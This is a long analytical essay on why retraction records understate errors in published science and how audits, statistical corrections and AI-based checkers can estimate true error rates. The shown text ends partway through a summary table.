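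The crystal structures are computer models of molecules. The quality measure includes how far the distances between atoms in a model differ from known values, and it adjusts for the molecule's complexity. Structures in Cell, Molecular Cell, Nature, Science and the EMBO Journal were worse than average. A poor score means the model is probably less accurate, but the paper's biological conclusion may still be right.

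Gene-name errors occur when Excel turns a gene's name into a date or a number. They don't necessarily affect a paper's findings. The researchers who counted them suspected that high-ranking journals have more of these errors because they publish longer lists of genes. A paper with 5,000 gene names is more likely to contain an error than one with 50, even if both papers' authors are equally careful.

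Errors in p-values bear more directly on correctness. Szucs and Ioannidis checked 18 psychology and cognitive neuroscience journals for p-values that didn't match the reported data, where the mismatch changed whether the result was significant. These errors were more common in journals with higher impact factors, and most made non-significant results look significant.

*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022), a much larger study, found no such clear pattern. It used results from statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the other numbers authors report. Its data covered 667,208 statistical tests in 45,144 articles and 190 attempts to replicate findings. Impact factor was a weak and inconsistent predictor of quality, and higher impact factors sometimes went with lower quality. The study used 2017 impact factors for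 papers published as far back as 1985, which may have hidden some of the relationship.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. In 650 neuroscience studies, Brembs, Button and Munafò found practically no correlation between power and impact factor (−0.01). Dougherty and Horne cite studies in social psychology and cognitive neuroscience that found a correlation of about −0.42. Low power is a weakness of method that makes a significant result more likely to be false or exaggerated, but it doesn't mean that any particular result is wrong.

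Duplicated images are the exception, since high-ranking journals have fewer of them. Brembs suggests that these journals may be better at detecting duplicates, perhaps because they have better software. If so, they catch this kind of error before publication.

These studies are fairly good evidence that high-ranking journals are not much more reliable than others, and may be less reliable in some fields. They are weaker evidence about why such journals retract more, because journals rarely retract a paper over a gene name error or low statistical power, and none of these checks would catch skillfully fabricated data. So fraud could be much more common in high-ranking journals even if p-value errors were not.

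Brembs's cautious reading of the evidence also creates a problem for his view of scrutiny. He writes that none of the effects is a clear difference between journals, and that the most conservative conclusion is that reliability doesn't depend on where a paper appears. If that also holds for errors that deserve retraction, high-ranking journals don't publish more of these errors, and their higher retraction rate would have to come from readers or from the journals' own policies. To avoid this conclusion, he would need evidence that serious errors or fraud vary much more between journals than the problems in the table do.

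### What retraction data can still contribute

In January 2026, Brembs wrote on his blog that retraction data are nearly useless for questions like this. Retractions cover a tiny part of the literature, and it is extremely difficult to tell whether a high rate reflects more detection or lower quality. He still thinks lower quality is the more likely explanation for the high rate at high-ranking journals.

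He applies the same reasoning to male authors, whose papers have higher retraction rates. His evidence includes a study of PubMed articles in which papers by women spent 7.4% to 14.6% longer in review. He takes this to mean that women have to meet a higher standard. But longer review doesn't show that the published papers contain fewer errors; someone would have to check the papers to find out.

Brembs is right that retraction rates alone can't show whether errors or scrutiny explain why high-impact journals retract more, but the problem is that we don't know what share of errors lead to retraction, not that retractions are rare. Researchers can study a rare disease well if they find nearly all the cases or know what share they miss. Retraction data become useful in the same way once an audit has measured the error rates. In the invented example, errors are 1.5 times as common in high-impact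 journals and the retraction index is six times as high, so an error there must be four times as likely to lead to a retraction.

A single study could separate the three explanations. Researchers would take random samples of papers from high- and low-impact journals in the same field and check them for one kind of serious error, such as manipulated images or invented patient data. The share of papers with confirmed errors would show whether high-impact journals publish such errors more often. To compare scrutiny, the researchers would look up how many of those errors readers had already reported. To compare the journals' willingness to retract, they would report the remaining errors to every journal in the same way and count how many papers each one retracted.

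If 3% of papers in high-impact journals and 2% in other journals had such an error, the researchers would need to check about 3,800 papers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Checking patient data for that many trials would take years, so image duplication, which software can help find, is a more practical place to start.

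## Errors and biases among the papers that are flagged

A journal can retract a paper whose findings are sound. By September 2011, the journal Gene Expression Patterns had retracted 49 articles, or 5.6% of those it had published since 1980. This was the highest share Grieneisen and Zhang found among the 22 journals with at least 15 retractions. But it retracted all 49 because the publisher had accidentally published a whole issue of another journal, Mechanisms of Development, as Gene Expression Patterns. Counting every flag as a scientific error would therefore make Gene Expression Patterns look like one of the least reliable journals.

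### What each reason implies about the findings

Most retraction notices give at least one reason, and the reasons differ in what they imply:

| Stated reason | What follows for the findings |
|---|---|
| Wrong data or analysis | At least some are unreliable |
| Fabricated or falsified data | The paper is no evidence for them, even if they happen to be true |
| Plagiarism | They may be as sound as those in the copied work |
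| Duplicate publication | They may be sound, but they appear twice |
| Authorship dispute, or missing consent or ethics approval | Nothing directly |
| Undisclosed conflict of interest | The authors had a motive to favour a result |
| Publisher's mistake | Nothing |
| Compromised peer review | Perhaps no independent expert checked them |

A notice might use "plagiarism" both for a review article that copies paragraphs from another review and for a trial report that presents another trial's numbers as data from new patients. The review can still be accurate throughout, but the trial report is false evidence. Compromised peer review, where someone interferes with the choice of reviewers or with their reports, is common among papers from paper mills, which sell fabricated manuscripts. A paper with compromised review is therefore more likely to be fabricated, but its data are not necessarily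 false.

Conflicts of interest rarely lead to a retraction on their own. *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* (Bočina, Mijatović and Marušić, 2026) found 748 retractions that mentioned a conflict of interest, which was the only stated reason in 32. The retractions also mentioned concerns about peer review in 429 cases and about results or conclusions in 231.

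Publishing misconduct was the most common reason in Grieneisen and Zhang's survey, at 47%. Next came questionable data or interpretations, at 42%, which covers both fraud and honest mistakes. Publishers' errors were a reason in 9% of cases. Another 601 of the 4,232 notices they obtained, or 14%, gave no reason. (Their other figure of about 18% seems to include the 217 papers whose notices they couldn't get.)

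Even "research misconduct", a reason in 20% of cases, doesn't always mean false data. Of the 725 retractions Grieneisen and Zhang counted for research misconduct, 88 (12%) were of papers by the anaesthesiologist Joachim Boldt, and the stated reason was that the research lacked an ethics board's approval. *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* attributes 114 of 181 retractions to misconduct, but only 25 to fabrication or falsification.

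*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026), the most recent large count, covers 46,087 retractions in the Retraction Watch Database. Concerns about results or conclusions appear in 39.2% of them, third-party involvement in 36.0%, plagiarism in 30.8%, concerns about data in 25.5% and concerns about peer review in 22.7%. These reasons also overlap heavily. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found a median of three reasons per paper. The share of the 46,087 retractions with concerns about results or data could therefore be anywhere from 39.2% to 64.7%.

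If retractions are used to count papers with wrong findings, retractions for unrelated reasons are false flags. Publishers sometimes reverse a retraction, and Oppenlaender found 98 reinstatements in the database for these publishers, 86 of them at Elsevier. The number of reinstatements is a poor guide to how common false flags are, because most retractions are never reviewed again, and a journal has no reason to reinstate a plagiarised paper with correct results.

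### Notices that hide the reason

The stated reason for a retraction can also be wrong. Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, reviewed the same 2,047 PubMed retractions that Steen and colleagues later used to study delays. They compared the journals' notices with other sources, including news coverage and reports by the Office of Research Integrity, the US government body that oversees misconduct cases in federally funded research. An earlier study had classified 742 of the retractions, and Fang and colleagues reclassified 118 of those (15.9%) from error to fraud. The 742 included papers already classed as fraud, so the share of supposed errors that turned out to be fraud was higher than 15.9%.

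One notice gave "flaws in methodological execution and data analysis" as the reason, but a Harvard investigation had found many instances of fabrication and falsification. According to another notice, follow-up experiments had shown that one figure was incorrect. The Office of Research Integrity later reported that the first author had knowingly picked an image that showed the desired result.

Authors often write their own retraction notices and may not want to incriminate themselves. Journals also often publish the notice before an investigation has finished, and the cases that the Office of Research Integrity closed between 2001 and 2010 took more than 20 months on average. Corbyn's *Misconduct Is the Main Cause of Retractions in Life-Sciences Journals* quotes the medical writer Elizabeth Wager, who had found many notices that "seemed deliberately obscure or vague". She suspects that authors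 and journals want to save face or avoid libel charges. The Journal of Biological Chemistry routinely declined to explain its retractions, and 119 of the papers in Fang and colleagues' review had no stated reason for retraction.

*Correcting the literature: Improvement trends seen in contents of retraction notices* (2018) is more encouraging, because 122 of the 123 notices it covers gave a clear reason. But a clear reason can still be false or incomplete, as with the notice about the incorrect figure, which was quite specific but left out the fraud.

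After their corrections, Fang and colleagues attributed 43.4% of the retractions to fraud or suspected fraud, 21.3% to error, 14.2% to duplicate publication and 9.8% to plagiarism. Older work had found nearly the opposite. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* reports that Nath and colleagues studied 395 papers retracted between 1982 and 2002 and attributed 61.8% of the retractions to unintentional error and 27.1% to misconduct. Hidden fraud can't explain the whole difference, because retractions for plagiarism and duplicate publication became common only after 2005.

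Reclassifying a paper from error to fraud makes little difference to whether its finding is reliable, since the data were bad either way, so the 15.9% is not a rate of false flags. It does make the author's other papers much more suspect than one honest mistake would. A vague notice could also give a harmless reason, such as an authorship dispute, when the result was wrong, and the 15.9% doesn't measure how often that happens.

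Some researchers try to select the relevant retractions by searching the stated reasons. For *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the keywords "falsification", "manipulation" and "misconduct" to find fraud, and "error", "contamination" and "unreliable" to find error. They combined the two groups, so a fraud that a journal described as an error stays in their data. But "misconduct" is a vague word. Oppenlaender counts 4,432 retractions for misconduct at IEEE, the engineering society, and 9,526 of IEEE's 10,094 notices give little or no information. At least 3,864 of the misconduct retractions must therefore have such notices, which are little help in deciding whether the misconduct affected the findings.

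### Thousands of flags from a few investigations

IEEE and Hindawi together account for 47% of the retractions in Oppenlaender's data. Almost all of IEEE's are conference papers. Most of Hindawi's 11,486 retractions came after Wiley bought the company. Wiley investigated paper mills there and retracted their output in bulk. Of Hindawi's retraction notices, 92% cite results or conclusions, 90% cite a third party and 77% cite peer review.

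Those decisions largely determine the overall shares. Without Hindawi's retractions, concerns about results or conclusions would appear in about 22% of the remaining retractions instead of 39%, and concerns about peer review in about 5% instead of 23%. The overall shares are therefore a poor guide to what typically goes wrong in science.

A publisher that retracts papers in bulk may have good evidence that someone manipulated the review process but may not have checked each paper's results. The retraction then falsely flags any sound papers in the batch. In the extreme case, ACM retracted the proceedings of two conferences in 2021 over compromised peer review. That incident accounts for nearly all of ACM's retractions.

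Retractions also cluster around individual researchers. In Fang and colleagues' data, 38 research groups with at least five retractions each accounted for 390 papers, or 43.9% of the retractions for fraud or suspected fraud. One discovery often leads investigators to the author's other work. After the journal Blood retracted a 2010 paper from Naoki Mori's laboratory, journals retracted 30 more of the laboratory's papers in quick succession. Twelve of Mori's retracted papers had been in print for at least five years.

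Honest mistakes can spread through a laboratory's work in the same way. Grieneisen and Zhang list 15 retractions by a group of Canadian physiologists whose experiments were contaminated.

Counting repeat authors doesn't catch every cluster of retractions. ACM, with its single incident, has the lowest share of repeat authors of all ten publishers. Its two conferences had hundreds of authors, and most of them had written only one of the papers. So although about 89% of the 148,508 authors in Oppenlaender's data appear on only one retracted paper, this doesn't show that most retractions are separate events.

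Clustering makes a large set of flags less informative than its size suggests. If *n* flags come in batches of *m* papers, the effective sample size is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar papers in the same batch are in whatever the researcher is studying. It is 0 if they are no more alike than papers from different batches, and 1 if they are all the same. With ρ at 0.5, 10,000 flagged papers in batches of 500 contain about as much information as 40 independent cases. If half the papers turn out to have wrong findings, a researcher who ignored the batches would report a margin of error of 1 percentage point, when it should be about 16.

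A larger sample from the same batches would barely help, and it wouldn't remove the bias in who gets caught. Once an author is investigated, problems in their other papers become much more likely to be found, while a careful forger whom nobody suspects may have no papers flagged. Investigations don't always extend to an author's other papers, though. Fang and colleagues mention R. K. Chandra, who committed fraud in clinical trials. Only one of his papers had been retracted, despite considerable evidence that others were fraudulent too.

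### Why 41 of 1,432 is not a noise rate

For *THEMIS*, a test of how well AI models recognise manipulated scientific images, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed examples of real fraud. They collected 1,432 retracted papers from Retraction Watch and PubPeer and kept 41, or 2.9%. This does not mean that the other 97% of the flags were wrong.

Most of the filters were unrelated to whether a flag was correct. Ma and colleagues removed retractions unrelated to fraud, such as voluntary withdrawals and publishers' mistakes, and cases of minor typographical errors, but they also dropped papers that were incomplete, had no figures or were not open access. They then kept only papers that matched their own types of image fraud, mainly splicing two images together, copying an object within an image and reusing an image. A retracted trial with invented patient data and no figures would be excluded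 even though its flag was correct.

The share of flagged papers that passes the filters also depends on the publisher. Image duplication is a reason for 33% of PLoS's retractions and none of ACM's, so the same filters would keep some of PLoS's papers but none of ACM's. To measure noise, someone would have to draw a random sample of flagged papers, choose one kind of error and check every paper in the sample for it, including those behind paywalls.

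### Flags that never reach the training data

Even a correct flag doesn't help someone who gets the paper without it. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) looked for retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models. He preregistered the study, fixing his methods and pass marks before running it.

Gracia searched the collection for the titles and years of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022 and got 12,651 matches. A first check failed because only 25 of 30 matches were correct. He kept the matching rule and checked another 150 matches, of which 145 were correct. This gives an estimate of 12,229 retracted papers in the collection (95% interval 11,694 to 12,470). For 115 of the 145 correct matches (79%), nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

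Two further checks failed. Gracia tried to count papers in peS2o that cited a retracted paper after its retraction, but the collection has almost no reference lists, and only 19 of 30 cases passed. He then used OpenAlex, a public index of research, and found that 212 of 397 retracted papers had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 as retracted. He also tried to check how the citing papers used the retracted work, but he could confirm only 24 of 32 citations and had required 28. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results, but he reports them only as individual cases.

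The estimate of 12,229 is fairly solid, since Gracia measured the matching error directly. The 79% figure is less certain because a single AI model, Claude, did all the readings, and no person reviewed the ones about retractions. Gracia also discloses that he co-founded the company that develops the measurement tool.

Not all of the 12,229 papers in the collection have false findings. The notices for 27% of the raw matches mention errors or unreliable results, and those for 7% mention invented or altered data. Notices also mention paper mills or rigged peer review for 22% of the matches, image problems for 17%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%.

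The missing notices further reduce the chance that a user of the collection will learn of an error. If journals retract 1% of the papers that deserve it and the collection mentions 21% of those retractions, only about 0.2% of the papers that deserve retraction are flagged there. The lack of a flag in the collection is then even weaker evidence that a paper is correct than the lack of a retraction.

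Gracia tested whether this makes models' answers worse, but only on corrections to EU laws. He showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. When he labelled each version with its date and marked the correction as such, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time. The labels made the task easy, and he didn't test whether labels in training data would have the same effect. A model trained on legal texts was no more likely to choose the uncorrected versions than the model it was based on, so the study doesn't show that uncorrected training data caused the wrong answers.

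### Asking a language model whether a paper is retracted

A model might still have learned about a retraction from news reports or blogs. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 retracted papers that had received a lot of online attention. GPT OSS 120B described 29 of them as retracted (18%), Gemma 3 27B described 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 described 19 (12%). Even when a model was right, its explanation was usually partly or completely wrong.

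At least one of the three models recognised 36 of the 161 papers (22%), and all three missed the other 125. If their answers had been independent, at least one model would have recognised about 63. The overlap suggests that the models learned about the same few scandals from similar training data.

Thelwall's question may have led him to underestimate how much information about retractions the models contain. He asked them to answer from the title and abstract, and many answered that the text gave no sign of a retraction, as if they had only searched it for a notice. A model with web access could look the paper up.

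The models rarely claimed that an unretracted article had been retracted. Thelwall also asked about 34,070 articles from eight journals, nearly all of them unretracted. Given titles and abstracts, the models wrongly claimed a retraction 28 times and correctly denied one about 48,800 times. Some of the false claims he found included detailed but invented retraction notices. However, when he asked whether the articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, the models answered yes for most of them, and Gemma answered yes for nearly all, so an answer of "not retracted" did not indicate approval.

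Thelwall is right that a model has only a small chance of dismissing any one valid study in this way, but retractions are so rare that most of a model's retraction labels could still be wrong. Suppose that journals have retracted 200 of 100,000 papers. A model that identifies 18% of those would correctly label 36. At the false-positive rate in Thelwall's test, it would also label about 57 of the other papers as retracted, so only 39% of its retraction labels would be right. The share would probably be lower for ordinary papers, because the 18% comes from some of the most widely discussed retractions.

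## Estimating true error rates from incomplete records

Correction records alone can't show how many papers are wrong, so researchers have either made an assumption about how closely people watch different journals or checked a sample of papers themselves.

### Extrapolating from closely watched journals

Murat Cokol and colleagues (2007) made an early attempt using 9,398,715 articles published between 1950 and 2004 in journals with a known impact factor. Journals had retracted 596 of these articles, about one in 15,800. The team estimated how many would have been retracted if every journal had faced the highest standard of scrutiny. In their model, a journal first screens out some flawed manuscripts, and readers may later expose flawed papers that got through. The journal's impact factor can affect both steps. They estimated that between 10,000 and more than 100,000 of the articles should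 have been retracted, depending on how pessimistic their assumptions were. That is roughly 0.1% to 1% of the total, and it implies that journals had retracted about 6% to 0.6% of the papers that deserved it.

A cruder calculation gives similar numbers and makes the assumptions easier to see. By September 2011, according to Grieneisen and Zhang, Science had retracted 73 of the 76,801 articles it had published since 1980, or 0.095%. If all journals had retracted at that rate, about 8,900 of the 9.4 million articles would have been retracted. If even Science retracts only one in ten of the articles that deserve it, then about 89,000 articles deserve retraction.

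The first step assumes that Science retracts more only because its errors are more likely to lead to a retraction. If Science instead publishes more bad papers, and errors have the same chance of retraction everywhere, then papers in the other journals have already been held to the same standard, and the 8,900 falls back to 596. The estimate therefore changes fifteenfold depending on why high-impact journals retract more, which is disputed. The second step needs the detection probability at Science, which nobody has measured, so the "one in ten" is just an illustration.

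The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmark. Acta Crystallographica Section E had retracted 123 of 31,152 articles, largely because of one fraud. Using its rate would give an estimate of about 37,000 retractions instead of 8,900.

### Looking at the images in 20,000 papers

In a uniform audit, researchers apply the same check to every paper in a sample, regardless of its reputation. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, examined 20,621 papers from 40 journals. Each paper contained the term "Western blot", a protein-detection method whose results appear as photographs of dark bands. They looked for images that appeared twice in the same paper but supposedly showed different experiments.

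Bik and colleagues found at least one duplicated image in 782 papers, or 3.8% of those they checked. In 230 of these, the same image appeared twice unchanged, which can easily happen by accident. In 356, one copy was shifted, rotated or reversed, and in 196 somebody had altered the image, for example by copying a band within it. They think the last two kinds are somewhat more likely to be misconduct, but they couldn't establish intent.

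At about the same time, PubMed listed 4,160 retracted publications among more than 24 million articles, or 0.017%. The rate of duplicated images was more than 200 times as high. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because PubMed includes many old papers and many without any photographs, and some duplicated images need only a correction. But even if journals had retracted papers with Western blots at ten times the average rate, and every one of those retractions had been for a duplicated image, they would have retracted fewer than 5% of the papers with duplicated images. Retraction rates in biomedicine have risen since then, but not by enough to close the gap. *Analyzing retraction trends in urology* counted 292 retractions among 679,874 papers from 2014 to 2024, or 0.043%.

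The 3.8% is probably too low for papers of this type. Bik and colleagues checked images by eye, so they must have missed some duplicates. They also didn't count images reused from other papers, or signs that authors had spliced an image or cleaned up its background.

The 3.8% is not a reliable estimate for other papers, though, because the rate ranged from 0.3% at the Journal of Cell Biology, which inspects images before publication, to 12.4% at the International Journal of Oncology. Results from other audits vary even more. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* found problems in 40% of articles on subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke, and cites rates of 6.1% for Molecular and Cellular Biology, 16% for Toxicology Reports and 19% for preclinical research on depression.

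Choosing papers by authors under suspicion also raises the rate. When Bik and colleagues checked 2,425 other papers by authors whose work had duplicated images, they found duplicates in 11.1%, nearly three times the original rate.

### Recalculating p-values

Psychologists usually report a statistical test as a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends mainly on the sample size) and a p-value. The first two determine the p-value, so the program statcheck can recalculate it and catch mismatches. It reads only tests in the standard American Psychological Association format.

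Statcheck allows for rounding. Suppose a paper reports *t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05. The p-value for exactly 2.0 is .055, which seems to contradict the paper. But the authors may have rounded down from a value as high as 2.05, which has a p-value of .0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran the program statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. It could read results in 16,695 of them, with 258,105 p-values in total. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic, and 12.9% had a "gross inconsistency", meaning that the mismatch changed whether the result was significant (percentages as given in *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*).

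Journals have never retracted more than 0.22% of articles across all fields in a year, so gross inconsistencies were at least 50 times as common as retractions. Most articles with a gross inconsistency don't need to be retracted, since one wrong p-value among many may not affect the conclusion. They need a correction if the mistake is real, but the paper alone often doesn't show which of the three numbers is wrong.

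Nuijten and colleagues tested the program on 49 articles that other researchers had already checked by hand. It read 67.5% of the results and missed most of those in tables. Of the results it read, it flagged 1.0% as gross inconsistencies, compared with 0.9% in the hand check. It was less accurate for inconsistencies of any size, flagging 7.2% compared with 4.3% in the hand check. The difference arose partly because the program counted "*p* = .000" as an error, and partly because it doesn't recognise adjustments for multiple tests.

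The share of papers with an error also depends on how many results each paper reports. Only 1.4% of the p-values in the large sample were gross inconsistencies. If these errors occurred at random at that rate, at least one would appear in 11.9% of papers with nine p-values, the median for PLoS, and in 23.5% of papers with nineteen, the median for the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology. One journal can therefore have twice the share of papers with an error just because its papers report more tests.

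Similar audits have found different error rates. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* reports at least one error in 63.0% of articles and a gross error in 20.5%, while *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* reports at least one inconsistency in 38.7%.

### An AI checker on 2,500 machine-learning papers

Statcheck can't detect invalid proofs or wrong definitions. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tried to detect such mistakes with a checker based on OpenAI's GPT-5. One instance of the model looks for objective mistakes in a paper, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. A second instance removes reports it classifies as false and marks as potentially substantive any mistakes that could change the results or mislead a typical reader.

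A check of 2,500 randomly chosen papers from the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, with at least one mistake in 2,481 of the papers (99.2%).

To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 reports on 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60% of them on average. These two numbers allow a correction:

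mistakes per paper = reports per paper × precision / recall

Multiplying by precision removes the false reports, which leaves 4.66 × 0.832 = 3.9 real mistakes per paper. If those are 60% of the total, the total is 3.9 / 0.60, or about 6.5 per paper.

To estimate the share of papers with an error, rather than the number of errors, we need a different correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978. Suppose a checker flags a share *A* of all papers, including a share *r* of the papers with errors and a share *f* of those without. Then *A* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and solving for the base error rate gives

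*p* = (*A* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

If a checker flags 30% of papers, catches 60% of those with errors and wrongly flags 10% of those without errors, then the share of papers with errors is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 40%.

Bianchi and colleagues didn't measure *f*, but their figures suggest it could be high. They imply about 0.8 false reports per paper. If these are spread at random, more than half of all flawless papers would get at least one, so a report is weak evidence that a paper has a mistake. The claim that nearly every paper has a mistake is better supported. If the 3.9 real mistakes per paper are also spread at random, only about 2% of papers would have none.

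### How far to trust the 6.5

The estimate of 6.5 depends on the precision and recall being right for all 2,500 papers. Here is how it changes under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Mistakes per paper |
|---|---|
| Precision 83.2%, recall 60% | 6.5 |
| Precision only 70% in papers with no potentially substantive report | 5.8 |
| Recall differs by type of mistake, as measured | 6.3 |
| Recall 80% on real mistakes | 4.8 |
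| Recall 30% on real mistakes | 12.9 |

The second row matters because Bianchi and colleagues measured the checker's precision only on papers with at least one potentially substantive report, about 27% of the 2,500. The checker may be more accurate on the other papers if their mistakes are mostly simple ones, such as a reference to the wrong figure. It may be less accurate if it tends to report trivial problems when it can't find a real one.

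The researchers also judged their own tool's reports, which could have made them too lenient. But readers can easily verify some of their judgments. For example, they give a counterexample with two nodes to one theorem about neural networks on graphs. They also describe typical false reports. In one, the PDF-to-text software had dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as a mistake.

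The third row uses the recall for each type of mistake, which ranged from 53.8% for cross-references to 66.7% for mathematics. Reports of mistakes that are harder to catch count more, which is a form of inverse-propensity weighting. This makes little difference here because the recalls are similar.

Recall on real mistakes is the biggest uncertainty. The planted errors came from only five papers, and even if they were perfectly realistic, a sample of 90 would leave a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. They may also have been easier to find than real ones, because authors and reviewers have already missed any mistake that remains in a published paper, while nobody had screened the planted ones. But Bianchi and colleagues deliberately made some of theirs hard, and many real mistakes are simple typos in formulas that reviewers didn't check. I think the planted errors were probably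 easier overall, which would make 6.5 too low, but nobody has measured this.

Most of the mistakes are minor. A mismatch in one paper between 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table counts as one mistake, and so does an invalid derivation step in another paper that undermines three of its four main theoretical results. Human judges considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive and the checker considered 76 substantive, but only 62 were considered substantive by both. The 27% of papers with a potentially substantive report is therefore not a base error rate for serious mistakes. To calculate that rate, we would need to know how many of those papers, and how many of the others, have a serious mistake that a person has confirmed.

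### Are mistakes becoming more common?

The checker reported more mistakes in newer papers. The average number per paper rose from 3.8 to 5.9 at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, from 4.1 to 5.2 at ICLR between 2018 and 2025, and from 5.0 to 5.5 at TMLR between 2022–2023 and 2025. The samples included about 100 NeurIPS papers and 200 ICLR papers per year, so the first two increases are unlikely to be due to chance. The TMLR increase is less certain.

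NeurIPS papers also got longer in this data because the conference began requiring appendices in the main file in 2024–2025. Bianchi and colleagues therefore reran the checker on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper and still found an increase. Longer appendices can't explain the whole increase, but ten pages may hold more formulas and tables than they used to. If papers have 50% more formulas and 50% more mistakes, each formula is as reliable as before and authors are no more careless.

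The checker could also have become better at finding mistakes as the papers' style or formatting changed. For this to explain the whole increase at NeurIPS, its recall would have had to rise from, say, 45% to 70% with no change in precision, which seems too large a change for four years. Poor conversion of older PDFs often produces false reports, so it would probably make the increase look smaller. Mistakes per paper therefore probably increased, but estimating by how much would require measuring precision and recall separately for each year.

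Other audits don't show a general decline in care. Nuijten and colleagues found that the average share of inconsistent p-values was stable or fell between 1985 and 2013. But Bik and colleagues found duplicated images in under 2% of papers up to 2002, 3.6% in 2003, and around 4% or more after that. They note that older figures often had lower resolution, which may have hidden some duplicates.

### Estimating what two checkers both missed

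Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting the marked fish in a second catch. Researchers can also use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of errors in a set of papers without planting any.

Suppose one checker finds 40 errors and another finds 30, and 20 errors appear on both lists. The first checker found 20 of the second checker's 30, which suggests that it catches two-thirds of all errors. Its 40 errors are then two-thirds of the total, so the total is 60. In general,

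estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that the two checkers find and *m* is the number that both find. The checkers found 50 different errors between them, so the estimate implies that both missed another ten. With numbers this small, chance alone could easily move the estimate to somewhere between 50 and 70.

The formula assumes that the second checker is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first checker found it. This is usually false, because some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 errors, and each checker catches 80% of the 40 easy ones and 10% of the 60 hard ones. On average, each checker finds 38 errors, 26.2 of which the other also finds. The estimate is then 38 × 38 / 26.2, or about 55, little more than half the true number. The easy errors make the overlap too large, so both checkers seem more thorough than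 they are.

Errors that neither checker can catch don't affect the estimate. If the first example had 1,000 more of them, the checkers would still find 40 and 30 errors, with 20 in common, and the formula would still give 60. Such errors could include a bug in code that nobody has shared, or the kinds of errors that every AI system has missed in tests with planted errors.

Two AI models are especially likely to miss the same errors if they were trained on similar data. Running one model twice is worse, because the second run will mostly find and miss the same errors as the first. A statistician who reads the methods and a program that compares images look for different errors, so they will find few in common, and the estimate will be too high rather than too low.

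False reports also push the estimate up, because two checkers rarely make the same false report. If five of the 40 reports and five of the 30 were false, and none of the false reports matched, the corrected estimate would be 35 × 25 / 20, or about 44. Someone therefore has to confirm the reports before calculating the estimate. With three or more checkers, statisticians can allow for some kinds of dependence between them, but errors that no checker can catch still don't appear in the data.

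### Bounds

When no assumption about the missing errors is credible, we can still work out the lowest and highest error rates that fit the data. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for surveys and policy studies, where people often don't respond or researchers can't observe what they need. For retractions, the bounds are almost useless. If all 596 retractions in Cokol and colleagues' data were deserved, the share of articles that deserved retraction could be anywhere from 0.006% to 100%.

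They become more informative when researchers have checked a large part of the literature. Statcheck found readable results in 54.4% of the psychology articles, and 12.9% of those had a gross inconsistency. If all of these are real, at least 7.0% of all 30,717 articles have one. The upper bound depends on what we are willing to assume about everything that statcheck couldn't read:

| Assumption | Articles with a gross inconsistency |
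|---|---|
| None about unread results | 7.0% to 100% |
| Articles that passed have no gross inconsistency in their unread results | 7.0% to 52.7% |
| The same, and articles with no readable results are no worse than the others | 7.0% to 12.9% |

The second row already relies on a strong assumption, because the program skips most tables. Many of the articles with no readable results probably have no such tests, which makes the third row's extra assumption more plausible.

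The lower bound is usually more trustworthy than the upper one, since it depends only on precision. Bik and colleagues found duplicated images in 782 papers, 3.8% of their sample. If those cases are right, the true rate in the sample is at least 3.8%, however many they missed. An upper bound also requires a minimum for recall, the share of papers with duplicates that they caught. If they caught at least half, the true rate is at most 7.6%.

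The same method gives a more cautious estimate for machine-learning papers. If the AI checker's precision is between 70% and 90% and its recall on real mistakes is between 30% and 80%, there are between 4.1 and 14 mistakes per paper. Readers who disagree with these ranges can substitute their own.

### Estimates by kind of error

It is tempting to combine such figures into one error rate for science. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* cites a synthesis that puts fabrication, falsification and plagiarism together at 14% of articles. But a combined rate depends on which fields and errors researchers happened to audit. The five image audits above that covered a set of journals, a single journal or a single topic would have a very different average if someone had audited five journals like the Journal of Cell Biology instead. The estimates are more useful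 separately:

| Kind of error | Papers | Estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any problem that deserves retraction | Articles from 1950–2004 (Cokol and colleagues) | 0.1% to over 1% | Why famous journals retract more |
| Invented references | Open-access medical papers, 2023 to early 2026 (Topaz's group) | 0.11% | The tool's recall |
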